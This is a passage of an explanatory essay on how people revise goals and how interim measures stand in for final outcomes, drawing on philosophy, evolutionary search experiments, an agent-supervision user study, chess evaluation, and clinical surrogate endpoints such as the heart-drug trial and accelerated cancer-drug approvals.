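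March himself identified a further difficulty, which he called the competency trap. How well someone does at an activity depends on its potential and on their skill. Practice raises their skill, so they may come to prefer whatever they tried first. The accountant might conclude after a year that she is a born singer, though with the same practice she would have loved chess more. March told Dong and Workiewicz that people also tend to abandon things after an early failure, before they know much about them. He recommended running small experiments and not learning too fast from a few cases. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020) interprets his whole career as an argument that organisations need both careful procedure and "sensible foolishness". On this reading, March was recommending occasional experiments with goals, which is easier to defend than doing without goals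 altogether.

### Choices that change the chooser

Small experiments don't help when the only way to try something is to commit to it. Paul (2019) describes an invitation to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted can tell you about it, but you can't know what it is like without becoming one. The example comes from L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, whose main real-life case is having a first child. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, summarises the argument that such experiences teach people something they couldn't otherwise learn and also change their point of view.

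The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes two problems for anyone trying to calculate the expected value of having a child. They can't say how good the experience would be for them, because that depends largely on what it is like, which they can't know beforehand. And even if they could, the preferences they used in the calculation might change after the birth.

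Some philosophers reply that people can know a good deal in advance. Elizabeth Harman points out that some people have helped raise a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. Paul answers that parenthood may then not be transformative for them, because they have already had the relevant experience. This answer protects the theory but means that it applies to fewer real decisions.

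Other critics say that people can know an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into but nobody can describe, and it seems rational to look. Paul replies that a person making a life-changing choice should assign the values themselves instead of borrowing them from others. That seems too strict, since people often rely on advice about careers and marriages. Sarah Moss gives a better reason for caution. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have one can't assume that her chance is 50%.

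To deal with changing preferences, Richard Pettigrew proposes that people give some weight to the values of each of their past, present and future selves. As a made-up example, suppose a woman currently rates life without children at 8 and life as a parent at 5. If she stays childless, her later self will still rate that life at 8. If she has a child, there is a 90% chance that her later self will rate parenthood at 10 and a 10% chance that she will rate it at 0, which averages 9. If her later self gets a weight of *w* and her present self gets 1 − *w*, parenthood scores

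5(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 5 + 4*w*,

while childlessness scores 8. With equal weights, parenthood scores 7 and she should stay childless. If her later self gets more than three-quarters of the weight, she should have the child.

The calculation therefore depends on a weight that neither self can set impartially. It also assumes that a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from the other, which is as hard to establish as an exchange rate between reading and music. Paul also objects that the calculation treats a person's future selves as other people.

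In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a more gradual change. A student takes a music appreciation class in the hope of coming to love classical music. Most of it still puts the student to sleep, so they promise themselves chocolate for sitting through a symphony. The chocolate isn't reason enough to listen for a whole term, and the student doesn't yet have the love of music that would be. Callard says that the student acts on a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a value they only partly grasp. The student knows that their present view of the music is inadequate and expects to improve it. Unlike Paul's vampire, they can learn a little, judge how it is going and carry on.

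Expecting to appreciate something later doesn't guarantee that there is anything to appreciate. A cult recruit also believes that understanding will come with commitment. The student could check the expectation by asking people who dropped the class as well as those who stayed. If even the dropouts think there was something in the music, the expectation doesn't come only from having spent months on it.

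### Making success cheap

A person can choose a goal, pursue it efficiently and achieve it without having had any good reason to pursue it. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) raises the worry that if intending an end gave someone a reason to take the means, people could create reasons at will. Deciding to count the bricks in a wall, for instance, would give them a reason to spend the afternoon counting. Broome's solution is that rationality only forbids intending an end while refusing to do what it requires, so someone who has decided to count the bricks can comply by giving up the plan.

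Changing the goal afterwards makes success even easier, like firing at a barn and then painting a target around the holes. Suppose the council promised that its reading programme would produce a three-month gain. The pupils gain one month, but a survey finds that they enjoy reading more, and the council announces that enjoyment was the real aim. If it had measured twenty independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of seeming to improve by luck, the chance of at least one apparent improvement would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

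People can also lower their goals without noticing. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster called this *adaptive preference formation* and illustrated it with the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we judged a policy only by how well it satisfied preferences, keeping the grapes from the fox would count as no loss, even though the fox dislikes them only because it can't have them. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to enjoy what is available, and from learning by experience. One sign of sour grapes is that the preference reverses once the option returns, whereas someone who has tried city life and disliked it won't want it merely because a flat there becomes available.

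The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has warned that people can misuse this idea to dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good. An outsider can't assume that a contented person has merely adapted just because the outsider wouldn't want that life.

The council can still revise its goal honestly. It could write down its criterion before the programme starts and, if it later adopts another, report the results under both. It should also ask whether it would still have switched to enjoyment if the results had been reversed, with pupils gaining three months but enjoying reading less. It could then test the new criterion on next year's pupils.

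These checks work best for a goal that someone has made more specific, like the daughter's, because it can still be compared with the broad goal. They work less well for a new value. The accountant who now loves Bach would fail a test set by her former self, who was bored by Bach. She can at least ask whether she would still endorse the new value if she knew everything about how she came to have it.

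### Robots that ignored the goal

A well-known experiment in computing seems to support March's advice to explore. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used a program that imitates evolution to breed controllers for simulated robots in a maze. The program let the robots with the highest scores reproduce, with random changes. In some runs, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. In others it scored higher for finishing somewhere new. The novelty of a finishing point *x* was

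*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*),

the average distance from *x* to the *k* nearest finishing points of other robots, measured as a squared distance. A third set of runs chose parents at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
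| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

Even in the medium maze, the search for novelty took about a third as many attempts as the search for the exit, averaging 18,274 compared with 56,334. The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit. Robots that got stuck in one scored well, while those that started along the true route finished farther away and left few descendants. Someone solving the river puzzle who refuses to take two people back makes the same mistake of rejecting a necessary step because it seems to lead away from the goal. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), by another team, found the same weakness when the search for the exit failed in all 100 runs of the most deceptive maze.

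But the goal in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments never changed. They dropped a surrogate, closeness to the exit, and kept the true outcome. The program still checked whether each robot had reached the exit, and stopped when one did. They also had to decide what would count as new, and they chose a robot's finishing position, which suits a maze well. When they instead defined novelty by how close a robot finished to the exit, only 11 of 40 runs solved the hard maze. With the outer walls removed, robots could keep finishing in new places by wandering off into empty space. Lehman and Stanley warned readers not to conclude that searching for novelty is "better".

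Successful runs in the hard maze took about 35,000 attempts on average, far more than the number of curricula a town could try. The experiment shows that exploring can work better than aiming for a goal when it is practical to make many attempts and success is easy to recognise. The robots' designers had already chosen the goal, so the experiment didn't test whether people who explore will find goals worth having.

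### People who changed their requests

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed people whose goals could change. In each of three studies, twelve employees of a large technology firm supervised Magentic-UI, an AI system that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first study, each participant spent an hour thinking aloud while using the system. Participants ran three set tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and working out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They then chose a task of their own.

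Seven of the twelve changed their requests after seeing some or all of the results. Five added dishes after seeing the menu, or made similar changes, three wanted the results in a different format, and one asked for a comparison of several restaurants when the first one's website caused problems.

Other participants had to make a goal more specific. The aquarium's prices varied from day to day, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. The system couldn't have worked out from the request which one each person would want. Another participant noticed that the recipe list had only five of the six relevant recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". We can't tell from the study whether this was a sensible judgement about a minor task or a lower standard adopted because the result fell short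 of the original one.

Participants could change which price to compare, but a correct answer still had to match what the aquarium charged. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues scored the results by each participant's revised request and were lenient about details that nobody had specified, yet ten of the twelve aquarium answers were wrong. The most common reason was that the system had estimated the youth price when it couldn't find it.

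The sample was small, all the participants had used AI agents before, and the tasks were short and mattered little to them. The study therefore shows that such changes happen, but not how common they are elsewhere. The other two studies used questions with set answers, so they couldn't test how people revise a goal, but they did test whether spelling one out helps. In the third study, participants checked some answers using a list of the task's requirements and the system's assumptions. They judged 77% of answers correctly with the list and 73% without it, too small a difference to mean much in a study of this size. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it. Three of the twelve participants also disagreed with some of the assumptions and said they would have changed them if the task had been their own.

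## What makes an interim measure a valid stand-in

A council that wants its pupils to have better adult lives can't wait thirty years to judge a reading programme, so it needs an interim measure it can trust. Chess programs also need an interim measure at every move, so they look some number of moves ahead and score the resulting positions with an *evaluation function*. A simple one counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts the opponent's total.

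### A perfect score for a game

An ideal evaluation function equals the result at the end of the game, for instance 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Until then, it stays constant as long as both sides play their best moves. Every position must therefore have the same score as the result that best play leads to from there. A player with such a function could avoid every mistake by looking one move ahead.

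Nobody has such a function for chess, but some simpler games have one. In one, two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. With best play, the player to move wins unless the number of matches is a multiple of four. The first player should therefore take one match, leaving 20. If the opponent takes three, the first player takes one and leaves 16, and so on down to zero. At every stage, checking whether the pile is a multiple of four correctly predicts that the first player will win.

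Counting chess pieces doesn't meet this standard. If a player gives up a queen to force checkmate three moves later, the count falls by nine even though the win was certain throughout. Programmers can check for such changes without knowing how the game ends, because a score that changes along the best line of play must have been wrong at some point. In the 1980s, researchers used this idea to have a program learn the relative values of the pieces. But a function that scores every position as zero is useless even though it never changes, so the score must also match the real result at the end of the game.

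Outside such games, chance affects what happens, so no interim measure can stay constant until the final result. The nearest equivalent is an accurate forecast, which changes only when something unpredictable happens. A chess position also contains everything that matters for the rest of the game, apart from a few details such as whether the king has already moved. Identical positions are therefore worth the same however the players reached them. In medicine, by contrast, two patients with the same blood pressure may have different prospects, because one lowered it by exercising and the other by taking a drug that damages the kidneys.

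### Prentice's criteria

Statisticians describe the problem with three variables: the surrogate (*S*); the true outcome (*Y*), such as whether the patient dies; and the treatment (*T*), meaning whatever the researchers are comparing, such as a drug and a placebo.

In the 1980s, some researchers defined a surrogate as an easier measure that correlated well enough with the true outcome. But correlation isn't enough. People with nicotine-stained fingers get more lung cancer than other people, yet washing off the stains wouldn't prevent any cancers. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, therefore proposed a stricter definition. Under this definition, a test of whether the treatment makes any difference to the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it makes any difference to the true outcome. In simplified form, this requires two things:

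1. Among people with the same surrogate value, the true outcome doesn't depend on the treatment: P(*Y* | *S*, *T*) = P(*Y* | *S*).
2. The surrogate helps to predict the true outcome: P(*Y* | *S*) ≠ P(*Y*).

Correlation between the surrogate and the outcome establishes only the second criterion. The first requires that any effect of the treatment on the outcome show up in the surrogate. Once the surrogate's value is known, how the patient reached it should no longer matter for predicting the outcome, just as a player can judge a chess position without knowing the moves that led to it.

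Prentice applied the criteria to breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count advanced cancers instead of waiting to count deaths. Suppose that 30% of women with advanced cancer and 0.1% of other women die of breast cancer within ten years. If 1,000 of 100,000 unscreened women develop advanced cancer, about 399 women will die of breast cancer. If screening reduces that 1,000 to 800, about 339 will. The calculation works only if the two percentages are the same for screened and unscreened women.

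It is hard to define "advanced" so that both percentages stay the same. If doctors count only the worst tumours, screening may also prevent deaths from tumours that fall just short of the definition, and the 0.1% will change. If they count nearly all tumours, screening will catch many of them while they are easier to cure, and the 30% will change. Prentice suggested that researchers might need a more detailed surrogate, such as one that also records whether any cancer remained or returned after treatment.

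A surrogate can also be valid for one comparison and invalid for another. Prentice thought that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in comparisons of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Similarly, researchers might use smoking records to compare education programmes that aim to prevent lung cancer, but not pills that aim to prevent it. Prentice considered it impractical to look for a measure that could replace a given outcome whatever the treatment.

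Researchers who have data on both the surrogate and the true outcome can test the first criterion by checking whether treatment still predicts the outcome among people with the same surrogate value. If they find no difference, the trial may simply have been too small to detect one.

### Three ways to improve the surrogate and do harm

A *surrogate paradox* occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate is associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the true outcome worse. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that this requires at least one of three conditions. The treatment may harm people in a way that doesn't involve the surrogate, something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, or the treatment may fail to raise the surrogate in the people whose outcomes depend on it. Made-up figures for the town's reading programme show how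 each can happen.

An interim measure can improve while the final outcome gets worse if a programme also has an opposing direct effect on that outcome. Suppose a programme raises reading scores by five points, and each point adds $100 a year to a pupil's adult earnings. If the programme also takes time from mathematics, and this lowers those earnings by $800 a year, reading scores rise but earnings fall by $300 a year.

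A surrogate can sometimes remain useful even when a treatment has a direct effect, meaning one that reaches the final outcome without passing through the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which is about cancer trials, considers drugs that can poison patients as well as treat the disease. If the risk of fatal poisoning is unrelated to how much a drug improves the surrogate, a greater improvement can still predict longer survival. If the risk rises in proportion to the improvement, patients may gain nothing from drugs that improve the surrogate more. A direct effect can also be helpful, in which case researchers who look only at the surrogate may reject a treatment that works.

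A *confounder* is something that affects both the surrogate and the outcome, and it can make a harmful change look helpful. Suppose pupils from well-off homes score 20 points higher than other pupils, and their families' help adds $10,000 a year to their adult earnings. Suppose also that each extra point lowers their adult earnings by $100 a year, because higher scores put pupils in classes that move too fast for them. Well-off pupils still earn $8,000 a year more, so a comparison that ignores family wealth, the confounder, suggests that each point adds $400. A council that raised every pupil's score by five points would expect each of them to gain $2,000 a year, but each would lose $500.

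*Raising the surrogate in the wrong people.* Suppose the programme suits confident readers but confuses struggling ones. Of 100 pupils, 60 confident readers gain one point and 40 struggling readers lose one. A point is worth one unit of later benefit to a confident reader and three to a struggling reader. The average changes are

surrogate: (60 × 1 − 40 × 1)/100 = +0.2,

true outcome: (60 × 1 − 40 × 3)/100 = −0.6.

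This example has no direct effect and no confounding by family background, and a higher score is good for every pupil. If both kinds of reader had been equally spread across the scores in earlier years, the council's records would show that an extra point went with 1.8 units of benefit on average. The council would then predict a gain of 0.36 units (0.2 × 1.8) instead of a loss of 0.6.

The same thing can happen even if all the pupils are alike. Suppose they would all score 5 without the programme, and that a pupil gains one unit of later benefit by moving up to 6 but loses three by dropping to 4. If 60 pupils move up and 40 drop, the averages change as before. Here the later benefit depends only on the score, so Prentice's criteria hold. Prentice asked only for a valid test of whether the treatment makes a difference, so a council that wants to know whether the difference is good or bad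 needs more than these criteria.

### Conditions that rule the paradox out

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together prevent the paradox, assuming that higher values of both the surrogate and the outcome are better.

1. In the treated group and in the untreated group, people with higher surrogate values are more likely to have good outcomes.
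2. Whatever level of the surrogate we pick, treated people are at least as likely as untreated people to be above it.
3. Among people with the same surrogate value, those who had the treatment are at least as likely to have a good outcome as those who didn't.

The proof takes two steps. First, if the untreated group had the treated group's surrogate values but kept its own chance of a good outcome at each value, its results couldn't get worse, by conditions 1 and 2. Second, if those chances were then replaced with the treated group's, the results still couldn't get worse, by condition 3, and they would now be the treated group's actual results.

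The third condition is weaker than Prentice's first criterion, because it allows direct effects as long as they aren't harmful. The second condition requires more than a rise in the average. In the example where all the pupils are alike, every pupil would score above 4 without the programme, but only 60% do with it, so the second condition fails. The council could find this out from the scores alone by looking at their distribution as well as their average.

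Nobody can check the third condition without knowing the true outcomes of treated people, and the point of a surrogate is to avoid waiting for those. Researchers can check it in a finished trial, but then have to assume that it holds in the next one. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) addresses how researchers who validated a surrogate in one study can guard against the paradox in a second study, where they see only the surrogate.

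If several trials have finished, researchers can estimate the risk from how much the link between surrogate and outcome varied among them. According to *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026), one earlier method could also calculate the improvement in the surrogate needed to minimise the risk of harm. That method assumed straight-line relationships and normally distributed data, whereas the 2026 framework allows a much wider range of relationships. But past trials can reveal only the kinds of variation that occurred in them, so they are a poor guide to a new drug with a side effect that none of the earlier drugs had.

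A surrogate can mislead about particular people even when the average outcome improves. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes research on an individual version of the paradox, in which a person is harmed despite a favourable surrogate result. In the example with confident and struggling readers, by contrast, every pupil whose score rises benefits, and the average misleads because the gains and losses go to different pupils.

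### Heart drugs that suppressed the symptom

After a heart attack, people who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs can suppress the extra beats, but as the *Preliminary report* (1989) on the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial explains, nobody knew whether this reduced the risk of death. The trial recruited patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. The investigators first tested whether one of three drugs would suppress each patient's extra beats. The drugs initially did so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, whom the investigators then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo.

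The investigators stopped the trial of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, when it became clear that more patients were dying on them than on placebo. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports the final totals after an average of ten months of follow-up. The table also breaks the deaths down by cause.

| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
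| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

VanderWeele's three conditions help narrow down what went wrong. The drugs had already suppressed the extra beats of every patient who entered the randomised part of the trial, so they are unlikely to have improved the surrogate only in the wrong people. Confounding is plausible, because a badly damaged heart might cause both extra beats and sudden death. But if the extra beats were merely a sign of damage, suppressing them should not have changed the number of deaths. The excess deaths therefore suggest that the drugs also did harm directly. There is little reason to believe the alternative, that the extra beats were protecting patients.

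The investigators couldn't identify how the drugs caused the deaths. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, but 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with three on placebo. The investigators would have recommended the drugs if they had measured only the suppression of abnormal heartbeats, and would have judged them harmless if they had counted only non-fatal complications.

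### Combining several measures into a forecast

A surrogate can fail because a single measure misses some of a treatment's effects. A change in schooling might affect adult earnings through mathematics, language and social skills, but a mathematics test measures only the first. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measures into a forecast of the true outcome. The forecast plays the same role as a chess program's evaluation function.

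The method uses two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that records each person's treatment and early results but not the long-term outcome. The other records the same early results and the long-term outcome, but not who had the treatment. The researchers then take three steps:

1. In the second set, they estimate the average outcome for people with each combination of early results and background characteristics. This estimate is the *surrogate index*.
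2. They use the index to forecast the outcome of everyone in the experiment.
3. They subtract the average forecast for the untreated group from the average forecast for the treated group.

In the simplest case, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the forecast and adding the results. Suppose each extra point in reading goes with another $100 a year in adult earnings, and each extra point in mathematics with another $150. If smaller classes raise reading by three points and mathematics by two, the estimated effect is 3 × $100 + 2 × $150, or $600 a year. The data determine how much a point in reading counts relative to a point in mathematics, whereas the council had to decide for itself how to weigh reading against music. But the data can do this only because someone has already decided that earnings are the outcome that matters.

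The method depends on a sound experiment and two assumptions. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's first criterion, applied to all the early measures together and to people with the same background. *Comparability* means that people with the same early results and background have the same expected long-term outcomes in both sets of data. A council that used the records of people who are now forty would have to assume that reading well at eight predicts the same long-term outcomes for today's pupils as it did for them.

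Athey and colleagues use advertising to show how a forecast can go wrong. If a company's past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably interested in the product and more likely to buy it. A misleading advertisement may attract just as many clicks from people who have no interest in buying. Time spent on the company's website would help distinguish the two groups, so a forecast that uses both clicks and time on the site will probably be less biased. Similarly, using several tests makes it harder for a school to look successful by preparing its pupils for one of them.

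Athey and colleagues prove that the two data sets can't show these assumptions to be false, even when they are, because neither records both the treatment and the long-term outcome of the same person. But researchers can still work out how far off the estimate could be if an assumption fails by a given amount. For example, if comparability holds, and average later earnings differ by at most $100 a year between treated and untreated people with the same early results and background, the estimate is off by at most $100 a year.

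### A test with hidden results

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. Researchers had followed its participants for nine years. Athey and colleagues treated Riverside County as the experiment and hid its long-term results. They built the index from 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had received the training. In the full results, the Riverside programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The table compares two ways to estimate this figure from early data.

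| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme helped people most in its early years, so anyone who assumed that the early effect would last would have overestimated its long-term effect. The index came close with six quarters of data. For earnings, it gave an estimate of $239 a quarter, against a true figure of $249.

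Because the long-term results existed, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that surrogacy failed for employment. Comparability did fail, since people in Riverside worked about one percentage point less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same background and early results. This may have mattered little, because a gap that is the same for everyone lowers both groups' results equally and cancels out when the researchers subtract one from the other.

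However, the estimate depends heavily on surrogacy. Without that assumption, six quarters of data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. A researcher working at the time also wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough and three weren't. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. This would make an index more credible for a similar programme, although it couldn't guarantee that the programme would work in the same way.

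### When a hidden trait affects both

Random assignment doesn't protect a surrogate index from confounding, because the experiment randomises the treatment and not the early results. Suppose half the people in a training experiment are highly motivated. Without training, only they find work within six months. With training, everyone does. But later earnings depend only on motivation, at $40,000 a year for motivated people and $20,000 for the rest, so training has no long-term effect.

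A researcher who builds an index from untrained people will find that those with an early job later earn $40,000 and those without one earn $20,000. The index therefore forecasts $40,000 for everyone in the trained group and an average of $30,000 for the untrained group, which suggests that training is worth $10,000 a year. This estimate is wrong because an early job indicates motivation only among people who found it without help.

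If researchers could measure motivation, they could include it in the index. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) show how to use two kinds of indirect evidence to correct for a trait that nobody can measure directly. One might be a test that people took before the training, which reflects their ability but doesn't itself affect whether they find an early job. The other might be a later survey of how confident they feel about looking for work, which reflects their motivation but doesn't itself affect their long-term earnings. Each is only a rough guide to the hidden traits, but under further assumptions, researchers can use the two together to separate the effect of early employment from the effect of the traits.

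Hung and Chen tried the method on Job Corps, an American training programme. Their estimates closely matched the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. But the method needs suitable evidence of both kinds, and researchers must use their knowledge of the programme to argue that a test or survey qualifies.

The new method also keeps the assumption that the treatment affects the true outcome only through the early measures. Hung and Chen point out that researchers can't detect a direct effect from data of this kind, because the treatment and the long-term outcome never appear in the same dataset. If researchers had studied the heart drugs this way, with one set of data on drugs and heartbeats and another on heartbeats and deaths, they could have missed the extra deaths.

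## How well surrogate measures have predicted final outcomes

Researchers check how often surrogates are valid by comparing a treatment's effect on the early measure with its effect on the final outcome. Much of the evidence comes from medicine and online companies. Drug regulators approve many treatments on early measures and sometimes learn later whether patients lived longer. Online companies test thousands of changes a year on randomly chosen users and let a few of the tests run for months. Surrogates have a much better reputation online than in medicine, but the two fields have tested them differently.

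### What regulators accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies surrogates by the strength of the evidence for them. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* describes a *validated* surrogate as one with a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. Blood pressure qualifies because trials of many drugs have shown that lowering it reduces the risk of stroke. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong rationale but too little clinical data to validate it.

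A company can get ordinary approval with a validated surrogate. A surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit supports only *accelerated approval*, which lets the company sell a drug for a serious disease while it runs trials to confirm the benefit. The programme began in 1992 to speed up access to HIV drugs, but 85% of accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs (Fortune, 2024).

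In cancer trials, the true outcome is usually *overall survival*, the time until a patient dies of any cause. Two common surrogates are the *response rate*, which is the share of patients whose tumours shrink, and *progression-free survival*, the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies.

### Correlation across patients and across trials

Across patients, progression-free survival correlates with overall survival partly because people with slow-growing cancers do better on both, whatever treatment they receive. Like the link between nicotine-stained fingers and lung cancer, this correlation doesn't show that changing one will change the other. To learn whether a treatment's effect on progression-free survival predicts its effect on overall survival, researchers need to compare the two effects across many randomised trials, treating each trial as one data point.

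Filis, Filis and colleagues (2026), in *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)*, collected 18 randomised breast cancer trials with 9,617 patients. PFS2 is the time until the disease gets worse on a later treatment, or the patient dies. Across 20 treatment groups, median PFS2 and median survival had a rank correlation of 0.91, but the groups differed in their kind and stage of cancer, which could affect both medians. The correlation between the treatments' effects on PFS2 and their effects on survival was lower, at 0.71. Squaring this gives an *R*² of about 0.50, meaning that the effects on PFS2 accounted for about half of the variation in the effects on survival.

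| Surrogate | *R*² with first survival results | *R*² with longer follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| PFS2 | 0.51 (15 trials) | 0.31 (9 trials) |
| Ordinary progression-free survival | 0.60 (14 trials) | 0.56 (8 trials) |

The European regulator had recommended PFS2 for trials that can't feasibly measure survival, yet here it did no better than the ordinary version. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for PFS2's correlation of 0.71 ran from 0.20 to 0.89. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments, accepts a surrogate only if the whole interval is at or above 0.85, and rejects it if the whole interval is at or below 0.70. The evidence for PFS2 is inconclusive by this standard.

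Several Alzheimer's drugs remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Amyloid reduction correlates with slower decline more strongly across trials than across patients. Amyloid has roughly levelled off by the time symptoms appear, so changes in it don't track decline in untreated patients. Among treated patients, Chen, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) report only modest correlations in *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*. But across treatment groups in trials of newer drugs, the correlation between amyloid reduction and slower decline was 0.78.

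The correlation rises to 0.84 if the high-dose group in the ENGAGE trial is left out. The drug cleared amyloid in that group, but the patients did worse than those on placebo. Later analyses attributed this to a few patients who declined unusually fast and to lower exposure to the full dose. That may be right, but leaving out a group after seeing its result makes a surrogate look more reliable than it would have been as a forecast. Biogen, which helped develop two of the drugs, led the review.

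Researchers disagree about whether reducing amyloid improves cognition. One analysis of 14 trials found no substantial improvement, but another team corrected some of the data, added newer trials and found a significant benefit. The FDA has accepted amyloid reduction as a basis for accelerated approval but not yet as a fully validated surrogate. It approved the drug lecanemab on this basis in January 2023, and gave it full approval six months later after a larger trial confirmed that it slowed decline.

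### What later trials found

Jamal, Sahvan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs*, examined 60 approvals from January 2006 to January 2025, based on 67 trials. The main measure was a surrogate in 28 of the trials. Survival improved in 11 of these, and the improvement was statistically significant in seven. Quality of life improved in five.

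These figures don't mean that the other drugs failed. Twelve of the 67 trials had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether patients lived longer than they would have without the drug. A trial may also be too small to detect a real effect on survival. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* illustrates this with simulated cancer-screening trials, which detected an effect on advanced cancers 76% of the time but on deaths only 37%. So even a valid surrogate will often improve in trials that find no significant change in deaths.

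Surrogate measures have sometimes failed to predict final outcomes. The FDA gave nivolumab accelerated approval for liver cancer after tumours shrank in 14.3% of patients. A later trial failed to show that nivolumab was better than an existing drug, and the company withdrew it for liver cancer. Of the 15 accelerated approvals that Jamal and colleagues found, three had been withdrawn, two had become full approvals, and ten were still pending.

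*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 20 of the drugs (43%) had improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, 19 had failed to, and seven had no results yet. But 63% had received regular approval, according to Fortune. Companies often obtained regular approval with further surrogate results, so it doesn't show that the first surrogate predicted anything patients care about.

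Health services also have to decide whether to pay for these drugs. In England and Wales they rely on the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, reviewed 47 of its cancer appraisals from February 2022 to May 2023. Eighteen used surrogates, 37 in all, with the following support:

| Best evidence offered for the surrogate | Number of surrogates |
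|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 11 |
| Observational studies | 7 |
| Clinical opinion | 12 |
| None | 7 |

The appraisals quantified the link between the surrogate and the final outcome in only two cases. In one, the company estimated that a five-month gain in median progression-free survival would extend life by about 8.7 months. In the other, the company reported a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would predict a real improvement in survival. This threshold is useful because it accounts for uncertainty in the prediction. NICE recommended 15 of the 18 treatments for routine use, so weak evidence for a surrogate seldom prevented a recommendation.

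### What early approval gained

Waiting for survival results can also delay a drug's approval by months or years. *Value of Adaptive Trials and Surrogate Endpoints for Clinical Decision-Making* cites a study of advanced breast cancer in which median survival was 21.6 months and median progression-free survival was 7.1 months. Across cancer trials, *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* puts the median time saved by using surrogates at about 11 months, which it considers limited. But *Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data* describes a study in which a third of the medicines were approved on surrogates at least four years before evidence on survival appeared.

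Surrogates can also make trials smaller, because worsening disease is more common than death during a given period. This matters most for rare cancers, where researchers may never find enough patients to measure survival precisely.

Research funded by Johnson & Johnson, which sells cancer drugs, estimated that accelerated approval had given about 911,000 American patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life. A separate study of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, put the gain for its members at 76,000 years. ecancer reports that three drugs for melanoma and lung cancer produced over two-thirds of that gain, and that only 45% of the patients received a drug that later proved to lengthen life. Medicare spent over $20 billion more than it would have on alternative treatments.

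Early approval can therefore save many years of life even if most of the drugs don't help, as long as a few help a great deal. This supports having some route to early approval, but it doesn't benefit patients who take one of the ineffective drugs.

### Online experiments

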